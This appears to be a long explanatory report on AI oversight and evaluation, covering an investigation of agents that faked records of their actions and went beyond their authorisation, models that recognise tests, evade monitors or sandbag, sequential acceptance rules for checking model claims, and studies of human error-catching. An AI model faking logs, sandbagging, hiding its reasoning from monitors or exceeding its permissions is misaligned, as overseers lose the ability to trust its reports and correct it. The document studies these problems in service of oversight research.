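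Another possible explanation is that training had taught the agents to cooperate. One OpenAI researcher said that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but the agreed scope did not include investigating this. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had argued that investigations should cover root causes and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

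At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records of an agent's actions. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more convincing fakes would have been harder to find.

There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive. METR saw no evidence that Sol lied, but couldn't rule that out.

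A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for its restrictive terms. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

### Models that recognise a test

Steinhardt's sandbagging check assumes that a model given unlabelled tasks behaves as it would in ordinary use. If the model recognises those tasks as a test too, it will behave the same way in both conditions and the check will find no gap. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues more generally that once models can recognise tests and suppress bad behaviour during them, an absence of failures is no longer strong evidence that a model is safe.

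OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated already limits what its alignment tests show about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research found such awareness in 41.1% of samples when Astra was reasoning at high effort.

Suppose a model recognised 41% of an evaluator's 200 prompts as tests and behaved well on those regardless. Only about 118 prompts would be informative, and her upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1.5% to 2.5%. This calculation assumes the model is equally likely to recognise any prompt. But prompts that offer an obvious opportunity to misbehave are probably the easiest to recognise, and if the model would misbehave only on those, she would learn almost nothing from 200 clean results.

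She can make the test harder to recognise by taking her prompts from real use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks like these probably look more natural than invented scenarios, although a simulation can still contain clues.

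With access to a model's internal activity, she could also check whether the model distinguishes tests from real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* recommends training a simple classifier on that activity to predict whether the model is being tested. If the classifier reliably beats chance, the information is present inside the model, even if its behaviour looks the same in both settings. She would still have to find out whether that information affects the model's behaviour.

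### Reasoning text that reveals less

METR learned much about the agents' motives from their written reasoning. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", which shows that it knew Hugging Face's systems were off limits. Many agents looked for ways to alter the record of their actions, but they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning.

Investigators may not be able to rely on this with later models. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. These results mostly show what the model can do when instructed. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often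 than Sol. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and calls for auditing methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

The change mainly weakens the evidence from reasoning that looks innocent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a plan to sandbag appears in a sandbagging model's reasoning 60% of the time and never in an honest model's. If the evaluator finds no such plan, the odds that the model is sandbagging fall to 40% of what they were. If the plan appears in a sandbagging model's reasoning only 10% of the time, the odds fall only to 90% of what they were. Finding an explicit plan would be strong evidence of sandbagging in both cases.

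It isn't clear whether the decline will continue. OpenAI attributes little or none of it to recurrent depth, a new technique used in Astra, but the commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* questions this. According to Forkast, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has warned that expanding this kind of hidden computation could make written reasoning useless for monitoring.

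Evaluators can also watch what a model does. Forkast reports that, by OpenAI's measurements, monitoring actions alone works better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring actions should help detect sabotage, which usually requires the model to do something visible. It helps less with sandbagging, because a deliberately poor answer can look like an honest mistake. To detect sandbagging, an evaluator may need the access that Taylor and colleagues' auditors had in their second phase, so that she can train the model on a correct example and see whether its score jumps.

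## Deciding how many checks are enough

The pharmacist looked up six rows of the dose table, and all six matched. She could accept the table now, look up six more rows, or check all 24. An evaluator whose checks keep passing needs a rule for when to stop checking and accept the output.

Checking until the evidence looks strong enough can mislead, because each extra look is another opportunity for a convincing result to appear by chance. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes how the same habit misleads scientists. A team that reported benefits from "power posing" had tested about 25 people, then 10 more, then 7, then 5, looking at the results each time. The lead researcher later disowned the finding, partly because of these repeated looks.

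Zhang and colleagues developed a rule that lets the evaluator review the evidence after every check and stop as soon as she has enough. It builds on a protocol from Zhang and Sedoc's *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, which assumed an idealised evaluator. The new version allows for mistakes by both the person and the model.

### The acceptance rule

The rule uses three numbers, which the evaluator must be able to justify before she starts:

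- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check she carries out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that she carries out a check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model answers adequately, meaning truthfully and with enough detail for a true claim to pass.

A false claim fails if the evaluator carries out the check correctly and the check exposes the error. The chance of this is at least c × (1 − q). To be safe, the rule assumes that a false claim passes in every other case, including whenever she makes a mistake. The chance of a pass is therefore at most:

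q̄ = 1 − c × (1 − q)

If a correct check exposes a false claim half the time and she carries out 90% of checks correctly, q̄ is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55.

She keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each pass multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and she rejects the claim if a single check fails. She accepts it when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5%, she needs a score of 20. In this example each pass multiplies the score by about 1.82, so five passes bring it to only 19.9, and she accepts after the sixth.

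If she runs out of rounds first, she also rejects, but her note should say that she found nothing wrong with the claim.

### Why few false claims get through

The proof is easiest to follow as a bet, which is also how Ramdas and colleagues explain this kind of statistics. The evaluator starts with one coin and bets all her money on each check passing. A pass multiplies her money by 1/q̄, and a failure leaves her with nothing. If the claim is false, the chance of a pass is at most q̄, so on average each bet leaves her with no more than she had before (q̄ × 1/q̄ = 1).

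Now imagine 1,000 evaluators who each review a false claim and start with one coin. On average, they can't have more than 1,000 coins between them at the end. If, on average, more than 50 of them reached 20 coins and stopped there, those evaluators alone would have more than 1,000. So on average, at most 50 of the 1,000, or 5%, can reach 20 coins, however many rounds they play. This is Ville's inequality.

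The argument works as long as the chance of a pass stays at or below q̄ after every possible conversation, even if the rounds aren't independent or the model is dishonest and adapts its answers to everything the evaluator has asked. But the model must not influence which requirement she checks, or she can't justify any value of q below 1.

A score of 20 doesn't mean the claim is 95% likely to be true, because the probability also depends on what share of the claims she reviews are true. If the rule accepts 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, and 100 of 1,000 claims are true, she accepts 80 true claims and 45 false ones.

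### Why true claims can fail

A true claim survives a round if the model answers adequately and the evaluator checks the answer correctly. The chance of both is at least a × c. If K passes are enough to reach the threshold, the chance of acceptance after K rounds is at least the product of the K values of a × c. For example, if a and c are both 99% in every round, a true claim survives five rounds at least 90% of the time.

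The number a affects only true claims. A model that answers badly can cause a true claim to be rejected, but it can't raise the risk of accepting a false one above δ.

The conference schedule shows how hard it can be to protect against both kinds of error. Each of its ten sessions must fit the availability of its speakers and room. Each of the 45 pairs of sessions must avoid a clash of speakers and a clash of rooms, which makes 100 requirements in all. The organiser lists these requirements before she talks to the model. In each round she draws one at random, and the model must point to the relevant entries. If she draws the requirement that Lee's keynote and panel don't overlap, and the records put them at 10:00–10:30 and 10:15–10:45, she has found a conflict.

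Suppose the schedule violates only one requirement. A random draw finds it one time in 100, so q is 0.99. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, then:

q̄ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991

Each pass raises her score by less than 1%. After 20 passes it is only 1.2, and she needs 332 passes to reach 20.

If the schedule violates ten requirements, q is 0.9, q̄ is 0.91 and 32 passes are enough. But the organiser doesn't know how many it violates, so stopping after 32 passes limits the risk to 5% only for schedules with at least ten violations. A schedule with a single violation could pass all 32 checks up to 75% of the time.

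Even 32 checks are too many for someone who gets one in ten wrong. If the schedule has no conflicts and the model always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of acceptance is 0.9³², or about 3%. With 332 checks it is practically zero.

These guarantees cover the worst case, in which every mistake makes a true claim fail. If the organiser's mistakes are mostly overlooked conflicts, they do no harm to a schedule that has none. She can guard against false alarms by looking again whenever she seems to find a conflict, and failing the requirement only if she finds it both times. Suppose she gets each look right 90% of the time, independently of the other. She then confirms a real conflict 81% of the time and wrongly fails a sound requirement only 1% of the time. To rule out ten violations she now needs 36 passes instead of 32, but the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule rises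 from 3% to 70%. Looking again wouldn't help if she misread the same record the same way twice, so it would be better for someone else to take the second look.

For this schedule, she would do better to check every requirement once. If she made no mistakes, that would settle the question in 100 checks. Random draws would take 299 even then, because many would repeat earlier checks. Better still, a short program could compare all the times.

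Random checks are more useful when checking everything is impractical and a false claim would fail many of the possible checks. *How to Avoid Debate* proves related guarantees for questioning a single model. One of its two settings is a computation whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers it relies on are wrong. Random checks are less useful for the claim that a schedule has no conflicts, because one wrong entry can make it false.

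### The shortest and longest useful review

More checks make it less likely that the evaluator accepts a false claim, but also less likely that she accepts a true one. Let γ be the highest risk of rejecting a true claim that she will tolerate. If q, c and a stay the same in every round, the two limits on the length of the review are:

shortest = log(1/δ) ÷ log(1/q̄), rounded up

longest = log(1/(1 − γ)) ÷ log(1/(a × c)), rounded down

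If the shortest length exceeds the longest, no fixed number of checks provides both guarantees. The table gives examples for a 5% risk of accepting a false claim and a 20% risk of rejecting a true one, assuming the model always answers adequately.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Checks carried out correctly | Shortest review | Longest review | Both limits met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
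| 1 in 100 | 90% | 332 | 2 | No |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 32 | 2 | No |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 29 | 22 | No |
| 1 in 10 | 99.5% | 29 | 44 | Yes |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 6 | 2 | No |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 5 | 22 | Yes |

The minimum length of a review depends mostly on how well the checks expose errors, and the maximum depends on how reliably the person and the model do their parts. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, extending the review won't help. The evaluator needs checks that expose more errors, or a way to make fewer mistakes, such as a display that puts the relevant records side by side.

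People also get tired, and a longer review leaves less effort for each check. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up model in which a check is more accurate when more effort goes into it. Each correct check exposes a false claim 80% of the time, and the review may accept a false claim at most 10% of the time and reject a true one at most 20% of the time. With 20 units of effort divided equally, a review can have two to four checks and stay within both limits. With 180 units, it can have two to ten. The minimum stays at two because two checks are enough to meet the limit on accepting false claims. The maximum rises because the extra effort makes longer reviews less likely to reject true claims.

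### Five small checks or one full check

The evaluator could instead check the whole answer at once, which would expose any error if she made no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches on a mathematical example. A model gives a matrix (a grid of numbers), C, as the product of two other matrices, A and B. The evaluator can check this by multiplying A and B herself and comparing every entry of the result with C.

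Freivalds' check, from 1977, takes less work. The evaluator makes a random column t of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by t. The two columns always match if C is correct, and differ at least half the time if it is wrong.

Suppose the correct product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the model gives the last entry as 9. The columns differ if the second number in t is 1, but match if it is 0, because the wrong entry is then multiplied by 0. The same reasoning covers any wrong C. Each wrong entry is multiplied by one number in t, and whatever the rest of t contains, at most one of that number's two possible values can hide the error. So q is ½, and the model can't change this because the matrices are fixed before the evaluator draws t.

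The comparison uses 20-by-20 matrices and limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 5% and the chance of rejecting a true one to 10%. Both designs get the same total effort and the same calculating tool.

| | Largest risk of accepting a false claim | Smallest chance of accepting a true claim | Both limits met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

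The full multiplication misses the first limit because Zhang and colleagues assume that a person would get it wrong 6.2% of the time, and any of those mistakes could let a false claim through. In their example, a person carries out each Freivalds check correctly about 99% of the time, so five passes are strong evidence. Five is also the only number of checks that works, because with four the risk of accepting a false claim is 6.5%, and with six or more the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls below 90%.

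The value of q comes from a proof, but the error rates for the person and the model are assumptions. When Zhang and colleagues halve the mental load they assume for the full multiplication, its risk of accepting a false claim falls to 3.4%, and it meets both limits with a single check. The example therefore shows that small checks can beat a full one, but whether they do for real people depends on how much easier the small checks are. It also doesn't show any benefit from conversation, since the evaluator could run Freivalds' check on C without asking the model anything.

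### Adding follow-up questions

Random checks make no use of what the evaluator has noticed. If the model gives an evasive answer about Lee's sessions, the organiser will want to ask about Lee again. She can do this and keep the guarantee if she sets the chance of a random check before each round. In the other rounds, she can ask about whatever looks suspicious.

Let λ be the chance of a random check, and ρ the lowest chance that a correct random check exposes a false claim. In the worst case, the follow-up questions expose nothing, so:

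q̄ = 1 − c × λ × ρ

She uses this value after every pass, whether the check was random or a follow-up. She can't give a follow-up more credit just because it seemed probing, since she has no proof of how often such questions expose a false claim. She also can't replace a random draw with a follow-up because the requirement she drew looks dull.

If an average of one round in five is random, the organiser needs 1,663 passes for the schedule instead of 332. Follow-ups may well find a conflict much sooner, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

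Keeping the two kinds of round separate is simpler. Under Zhang and colleagues' protocol, the evaluator can decide before a round that its answer won't count towards acceptance. The organiser could alternate one random check with four of these unscored questions, and multiply her score by 1/0.991 after each random check that passes. She would need 332 random checks and about 1,330 questions, so the total would be almost the same, but a sound schedule would have to pass only 332 scored checks instead of 1,663. She could still reject the schedule if an unscored question revealed a real conflict, because an extra rejection never makes a false claim easier to accept.

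### When the model revises its answer

If the organiser finds a conflict and the model corrects it, the new schedule is a new claim and her score goes back to 1. The model has seen which requirements she drew, so any conflicts in the new schedule could be among the requirements she didn't draw.

The 5% limit applies to one review of one claim. If the model submits ten false versions in turn, the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one could be as high as 50%. One solution is to divide the 5% among the versions, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The total chance of accepting a false version can then never exceed 5%. If the checks expose half of false claims and the evaluator is right 99% of the time, each halving of the limit requires about one more pass.

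Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, take a different approach for systems that repeatedly revise their own work. Such a system might write a program, get a score from an automatic evaluator, and revise the program. If it stops at the first high score, each round gives a wrong program another chance to score well. Cho and Sun first collect wrong answers that scored highly on past tasks. They then measure how unusual each new score would be among those wrong answers, and combine this evidence across revisions until it crosses a threshold.

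Cho and Sun test whether the system can solve the task at all, rather than whether a particular answer is right, so evidence can build up across revisions. Their rule limits the chance of releasing an answer to a task the system can't solve, but it could still release a wrong answer to a task the system could have solved. In a test on programming problems, the rule released fewer wrong programs prematurely than rules that waited for a confident or stable score.

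The guarantee depends on the past failures being at least as deceptive as the new ones. *E-valuator* (2025) also relies on past cases to interpret an evaluator's scores. It monitors an AI agent at work and limits how often it flags a run that would have succeeded. Zhang and colleagues' rule needs no past cases, but it works only when the task's structure gives a value for q, as with a list of requirements or a matrix product. Most of the pharmacist's report has no such structure. She could use the rule for the table of doses, where every row is a requirement, but not for the recommendation.

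### Simulations with models in both roles

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), by the same three researchers, tests a looser version of the procedure with a second model in place of the human evaluator. One model, the prover, answered a multiple-choice question and supported its answer with three to five separate claims. The second model, the verifier, could accept the argument, reject it or challenge its weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. The researchers counted an answer as accepted only if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

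They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 513 from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer, based on Zhang and colleagues' analysis of these runs.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
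| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

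On GPQA Diamond, Haiku's acceptance multiplied the odds that Sonnet's answer was right by about 4.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Haiku was more likely to accept right answers. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. This is plausible, though the results don't show it directly. A person questioning a model about an unfamiliar subject could easily do the same.

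Sedoc and colleagues also call this kind of breakdown a "ground-truth-free signal" that the task is too hard for the verifier. That seems wrong, because someone has to know the correct answers to discover that the answers the verifier accepted are no better than the rest. An evaluator who relied on Haiku for new questions would have seen only that it accepted some answers and rejected others.

The figures for one pair can also vary a lot between runs. In the GPQA Diamond run shown in the table, Haiku accepted 55% of Sonnet's answers, and 93.5% of those were right. In another run that Sedoc and colleagues report for the same pair, Haiku accepted 77%, and 84% of those were right.

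A simpler method did at least as well as the dialogue. The researchers asked Sonnet each GPQA Diamond question eight times and kept only unanimous answers, which covered 72% of the questions and were right 91.5% of the time. This took eight model calls per question, compared with about three for the dialogue. But the two methods missed different errors. A dialogue with Haiku did not accept 8 of the 12 wrong unanimous answers, though it also did not accept 27 of the 130 right ones.

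Zhang and colleagues tested how the verifier, Haiku, handled deliberate deception by giving Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA Diamond questions and telling it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9%), though the increase could be due to chance. These rates are no higher than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, perhaps because Sonnet makes honest mistakes mainly on hard questions, whereas here it also had to defend wrong answers to easy ones. A model that had practised against Haiku might deceive it more often than one following a short instruction.

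None of these runs tested the acceptance rule. The verifier chose its own challenges, kept no score and could accept an argument without challenging it, so nothing kept its risk of accepting a wrong answer within a chosen limit δ.

Nobody has tested the rule with human evaluators either. The hardest number to justify would be c, because the proof requires it to hold in every round and against any model, including one that gives accurate records in a confusing way. Researchers can measure a person's average accuracy with planted errors, but a good average doesn't guarantee that c holds under all those conditions. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing people who check a whole answer at once, people who make small checks with all the evidence provided, and people who make the same small checks but must ask the model for the evidence. Such a trial would show whether small checks help and whether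 questioning the model adds any further benefit.

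## Measuring whether the evaluators catch errors

Before a hospital relies on its pharmacists to review a model's reports, it should find out how many errors they catch. Ordinary reviews can't show this because nobody knows which of the approved reports were wrong, so the hospital needs to test the pharmacists on reports whose errors someone else already knows.

### Two ways to get known answers

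One option is sandwiching, in which the pharmacists work without help from a specialist, who then scores their verdicts. She should decide on the right answers before she reads the verdicts or the model's arguments, or she may make the same mistakes she is supposed to detect.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a talk about experiments at OpenAI, Jan Leike points out that sandwiching stops working once nobody who could give better answers is left to hire. He suggests planting errors as one alternative, where the organiser deliberately adds a flaw to a model's answer. She may not know how good the original was, but the altered version is very likely worse, and she knows where the flaw is.

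She also needs unaltered answers, to see how often evaluators object to something that was fine. An evaluator who objects to an unaltered answer may have found a real mistake, so someone has to check the objection before counting it as a false alarm.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted errors in the output of an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers moved some of the judge's scores by at least two points. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told these experts that the judge could be wrong, but not that its scores had been altered. After discarding alterations that the experts couldn't fairly have been expected to detect, the researchers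 had 26 planted errors.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they rated their agreement with the score at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also gave a 1 or 2 to 10% of the AI's scores that were close to the reference score. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, so the overall figure depends on how many errors of each size the researchers planted.

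The experts gave their own scores before they saw the AI's. When the AI's score was a planted error, they changed their own only 21% of the time. Dong and colleagues conclude that spotting an error doesn't necessarily lead people to revise, but an expert who spotted a bad AI score usually had no reason to change their own.

### Three baselines

The pharmacists' results with the model mean little by themselves. The hospital should compare them with the results of the pharmacists alone, the model alone, and pure deference.

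The model's own score and the score for deference are the same if the model answers each question only once. They differ if the model could do better than the answers the evaluators saw, as it did in Bowman and colleagues' experiment when it had 20 attempts. They also differ if the organiser has planted errors, because someone who accepts everything will accept those too. To judge deference fairly, the hospital should calculate how deference would score with the share of wrong answers expected in real use.

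Leaving out the AI's accuracy on its own can change a study's conclusion. In the teaching-video study, the experts' own scores differed from the reference by an average of 0.87 points when they worked alone and 0.73 after they saw the AI's unaltered scores. The AI's scores differed by only 0.55, so the experts came closer to the reference with the AI's help but were still further from it than the AI alone.

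The AI's figure overstates its accuracy, though, because the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. The AI was off by 0.85 points when compared with the consensus of the experts' first scores, about the same as a typical expert. The experts' improvement also shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10 when measured against references that left out the AI's comments. Some of the remaining improvement may come from practice, since no group scored the videos twice without the AI.

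### When overturning answers makes things worse

The hospital should report separately how often the pharmacists reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, because how much each rate matters depends on how often the model is wrong.

Suppose evaluators check a model's answers to yes-or-no questions and flag 44% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the rates from the teaching-video study. Overturning a wrong answer then always gives the right one. If the model is right 90% of the time, 1,000 answers include 900 right ones and 100 wrong ones. The evaluators flag 90 of the right answers and 44 of the wrong ones. If they overturn every answer they flag, they correct 44 and spoil 90, which leaves 854 right. Their accuracy is 85.4%, lower than the 90% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

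Let e be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, d the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Overturning flagged answers beats deference only if it corrects more answers than it spoils:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

which rearranges to:

e > f ÷ (d + f)

With the rates above, the break-even point is 0.10 ÷ 0.54, or about 18.5%. The evaluators help if the model is wrong more often than that and do harm if it is wrong less often. The same formula explains the result of Recchia and colleagues' first study, where the participants' break-even point was about 32% but the model was wrong only 25% of the time.

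The break-even point depends only on the evaluators, so a model that keeps improving will eventually pass it. In the table, the catch rate is always 44%, and the false-alarm rate is 10% in every column except the last.

| Model's accuracy, and the score for deference | Accuracy after overturning every flagged answer | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | False-alarm rate needed to match deference |
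|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 78.5% | 59% | 14.7% |
| 90% | 85.4% | 33% | 4.9% |
| 95% | 87.7% | 19% | 2.3% |
| 99% | 89.5% | 4% | 0.4% |

The figure in the second column rises with every row. An organisation that tracked only that figure would think its reviews were improving while they fell further behind deference. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, even evaluators who caught every error would do worse than deference once the model was wrong less than about 9% of the time.

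A lower false-alarm rate also takes more right answers to demonstrate. To do as well as deferring to a model that is right 90% of the time, the evaluators need a false-alarm rate below 4.9%. The organiser could be 95% confident that their rate is below this if they raised no false alarms on about 60 right answers. For a model that is right 99% of the time, she would need nearly 700 right answers with no false alarms.

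Flags can still be useful for choosing which answers to check again. In the example with 90% accuracy, an expert who reviewed the 134 flagged answers and always settled on the right answer would raise accuracy to 94.4%. She would review about three answers for each error she found, compared with ten if she picked answers at random. With a model that is right 99% of the time, she would review about 24 answers per error instead of 100.

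As with the warden, the break-even point is lower if missed errors do more damage than false alarms. If they do ten times as much, which may be closer to the truth for a drug dose, it falls to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 10 × 0.44), or 2.2%.

The hospital shouldn't use these rates, since they come from agreement ratings on teaching videos. About a quarter of the scores in that comparison were planted errors, and people who rarely see an error may check less closely.

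### Where programmers missed the defects

A catch rate doesn't show why evaluators missed the errors they missed. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked for where people go wrong when they supervise a coding agent. Their 36 participants, from beginners to advanced Python programmers, each completed six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that caused automatic checks to fail in two, and wrote code with a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

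In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges. The silent defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the example supplied with the task nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. But a participant could reason that a charge followed by an equal refund should total zero, and test that case.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The table shows where the other 43 attempts failed.

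| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

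In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Most participants did check the code, but they didn't work out what should be true if it were correct. When a result exposed the defect, they usually recognised and fixed it. Training people in how to choose a test would therefore probably help more than telling them to be careful.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of failure. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

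After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. Participants had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in that first round, and they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. The share who did more than run the required checks stayed at about 92%. The biggest change was in how often they recognised the defect, which rose from 31% to 54%.

Participants may have learned to check better from the feedback, but they also learned from it that there was something to find. One participant said that after failing a task they thought they had passed, the questions seemed likely to contain a trap. The first round is probably closer to ordinary work, where nobody tells people that a defect is present. All participants got the feedback, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice.

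If seeing a failure makes people more alert, the effect may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a test that packs many errors into an hour will overstate the share of errors people catch in a normal week.

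### A faster interface that caught no more errors

Organisations can also use these tests to compare tools for evaluators. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display of what a web-browsing agent had done. The standard display lists the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one adds a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of the assumptions the agent made. Clicking an item shows the evidence for it.

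Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 72.9% of answers correctly with the standard display and 77.1% with the new one. The average time they took to correctly reject an answer fell from 271 seconds with the standard display to 230 with the new one. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was also higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

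Splitting the results makes the accuracy gain look even less impressive. Each percentage comes from 48 judgements, so the improvement amounts to two judgements. The published averages imply how these divide:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard display | 13 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| New display | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Participants caught the same number of errors with both displays. The whole gain came from accepting two more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Participants may work faster with the new display, but the confidence interval for that difference also includes no change.

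The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying, although it is also uncertain. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to it. The researchers wrote the lists of requirements by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a tick. Participants also tended to check the parts where correctness was easy to see, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

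In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw requirements and assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the two designs, so the higher rate may partly reflect errors that were easier to catch.

### How many errors and how many evaluators

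With a fixed budget, having more evaluators judge each answer means judging fewer answers. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of Google research, warn that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons between two models, one of which matched human ratings better than the other. They based the simulated ratings on five real sets of judgements on questions such as whether a comment is toxic. For each set, they looked for the smallest total number of ratings needed to identify the better model reliably.

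The best number of raters per item depended on what they measured. When they treated the raters' majority vote as the correct label, one or two raters per item worked best for four of the five sets, with totals of 250 to 2,500 ratings. When they compared the full spread of opinion on each item, 40 to 240 raters per item worked best, with totals of 250 to 1,000 ratings. The advice to use more than ten raters therefore applies mainly when disagreement between people is part of what the organiser wants to measure.

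*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise reports that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But raters' habits, such as being strict, carry over from item to item. When the Google group accounted for these habits in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item rose, in one case from 9 to 20.

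None of these studies measured how well people catch errors, and Pandita and colleagues had not checked their simulations against newly collected data. The coding study allows a rough calculation of catch rates because its six silent defects varied in difficulty. Participants fixed the refund defect 75% of the time. They fixed only 8% of the defects in a timetable task, where the agent merged back-to-back classes.

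With a spread this wide, the average of 39% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Part of that error comes from having only 71 attempts and part from having only six defects. Testing an unlimited number of programmers on the same six defects would reduce it only to about 8 points. Spreading the same 71 attempts over 24 defects would reduce it to about 6.5.

So an organiser who wants to know the catch rate should plant many different errors and have only a few people judge each one. She still needs evaluators with different levels of experience. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so testing only the hospital's most experienced pharmacists wouldn't show how well the others catch errors.

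### Mistakes nobody thought to plant

The organiser can plant only errors that she can think of. Leike warns that the choice of planted flaws matters a great deal and that it is hard to make them natural. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on bugs people had inserted into code, and it became better at finding bugs of that kind. The researchers then gave it to people judging model-written programs, some of which really failed. The judges did slightly better on average with its help, but the difference could have been noise.

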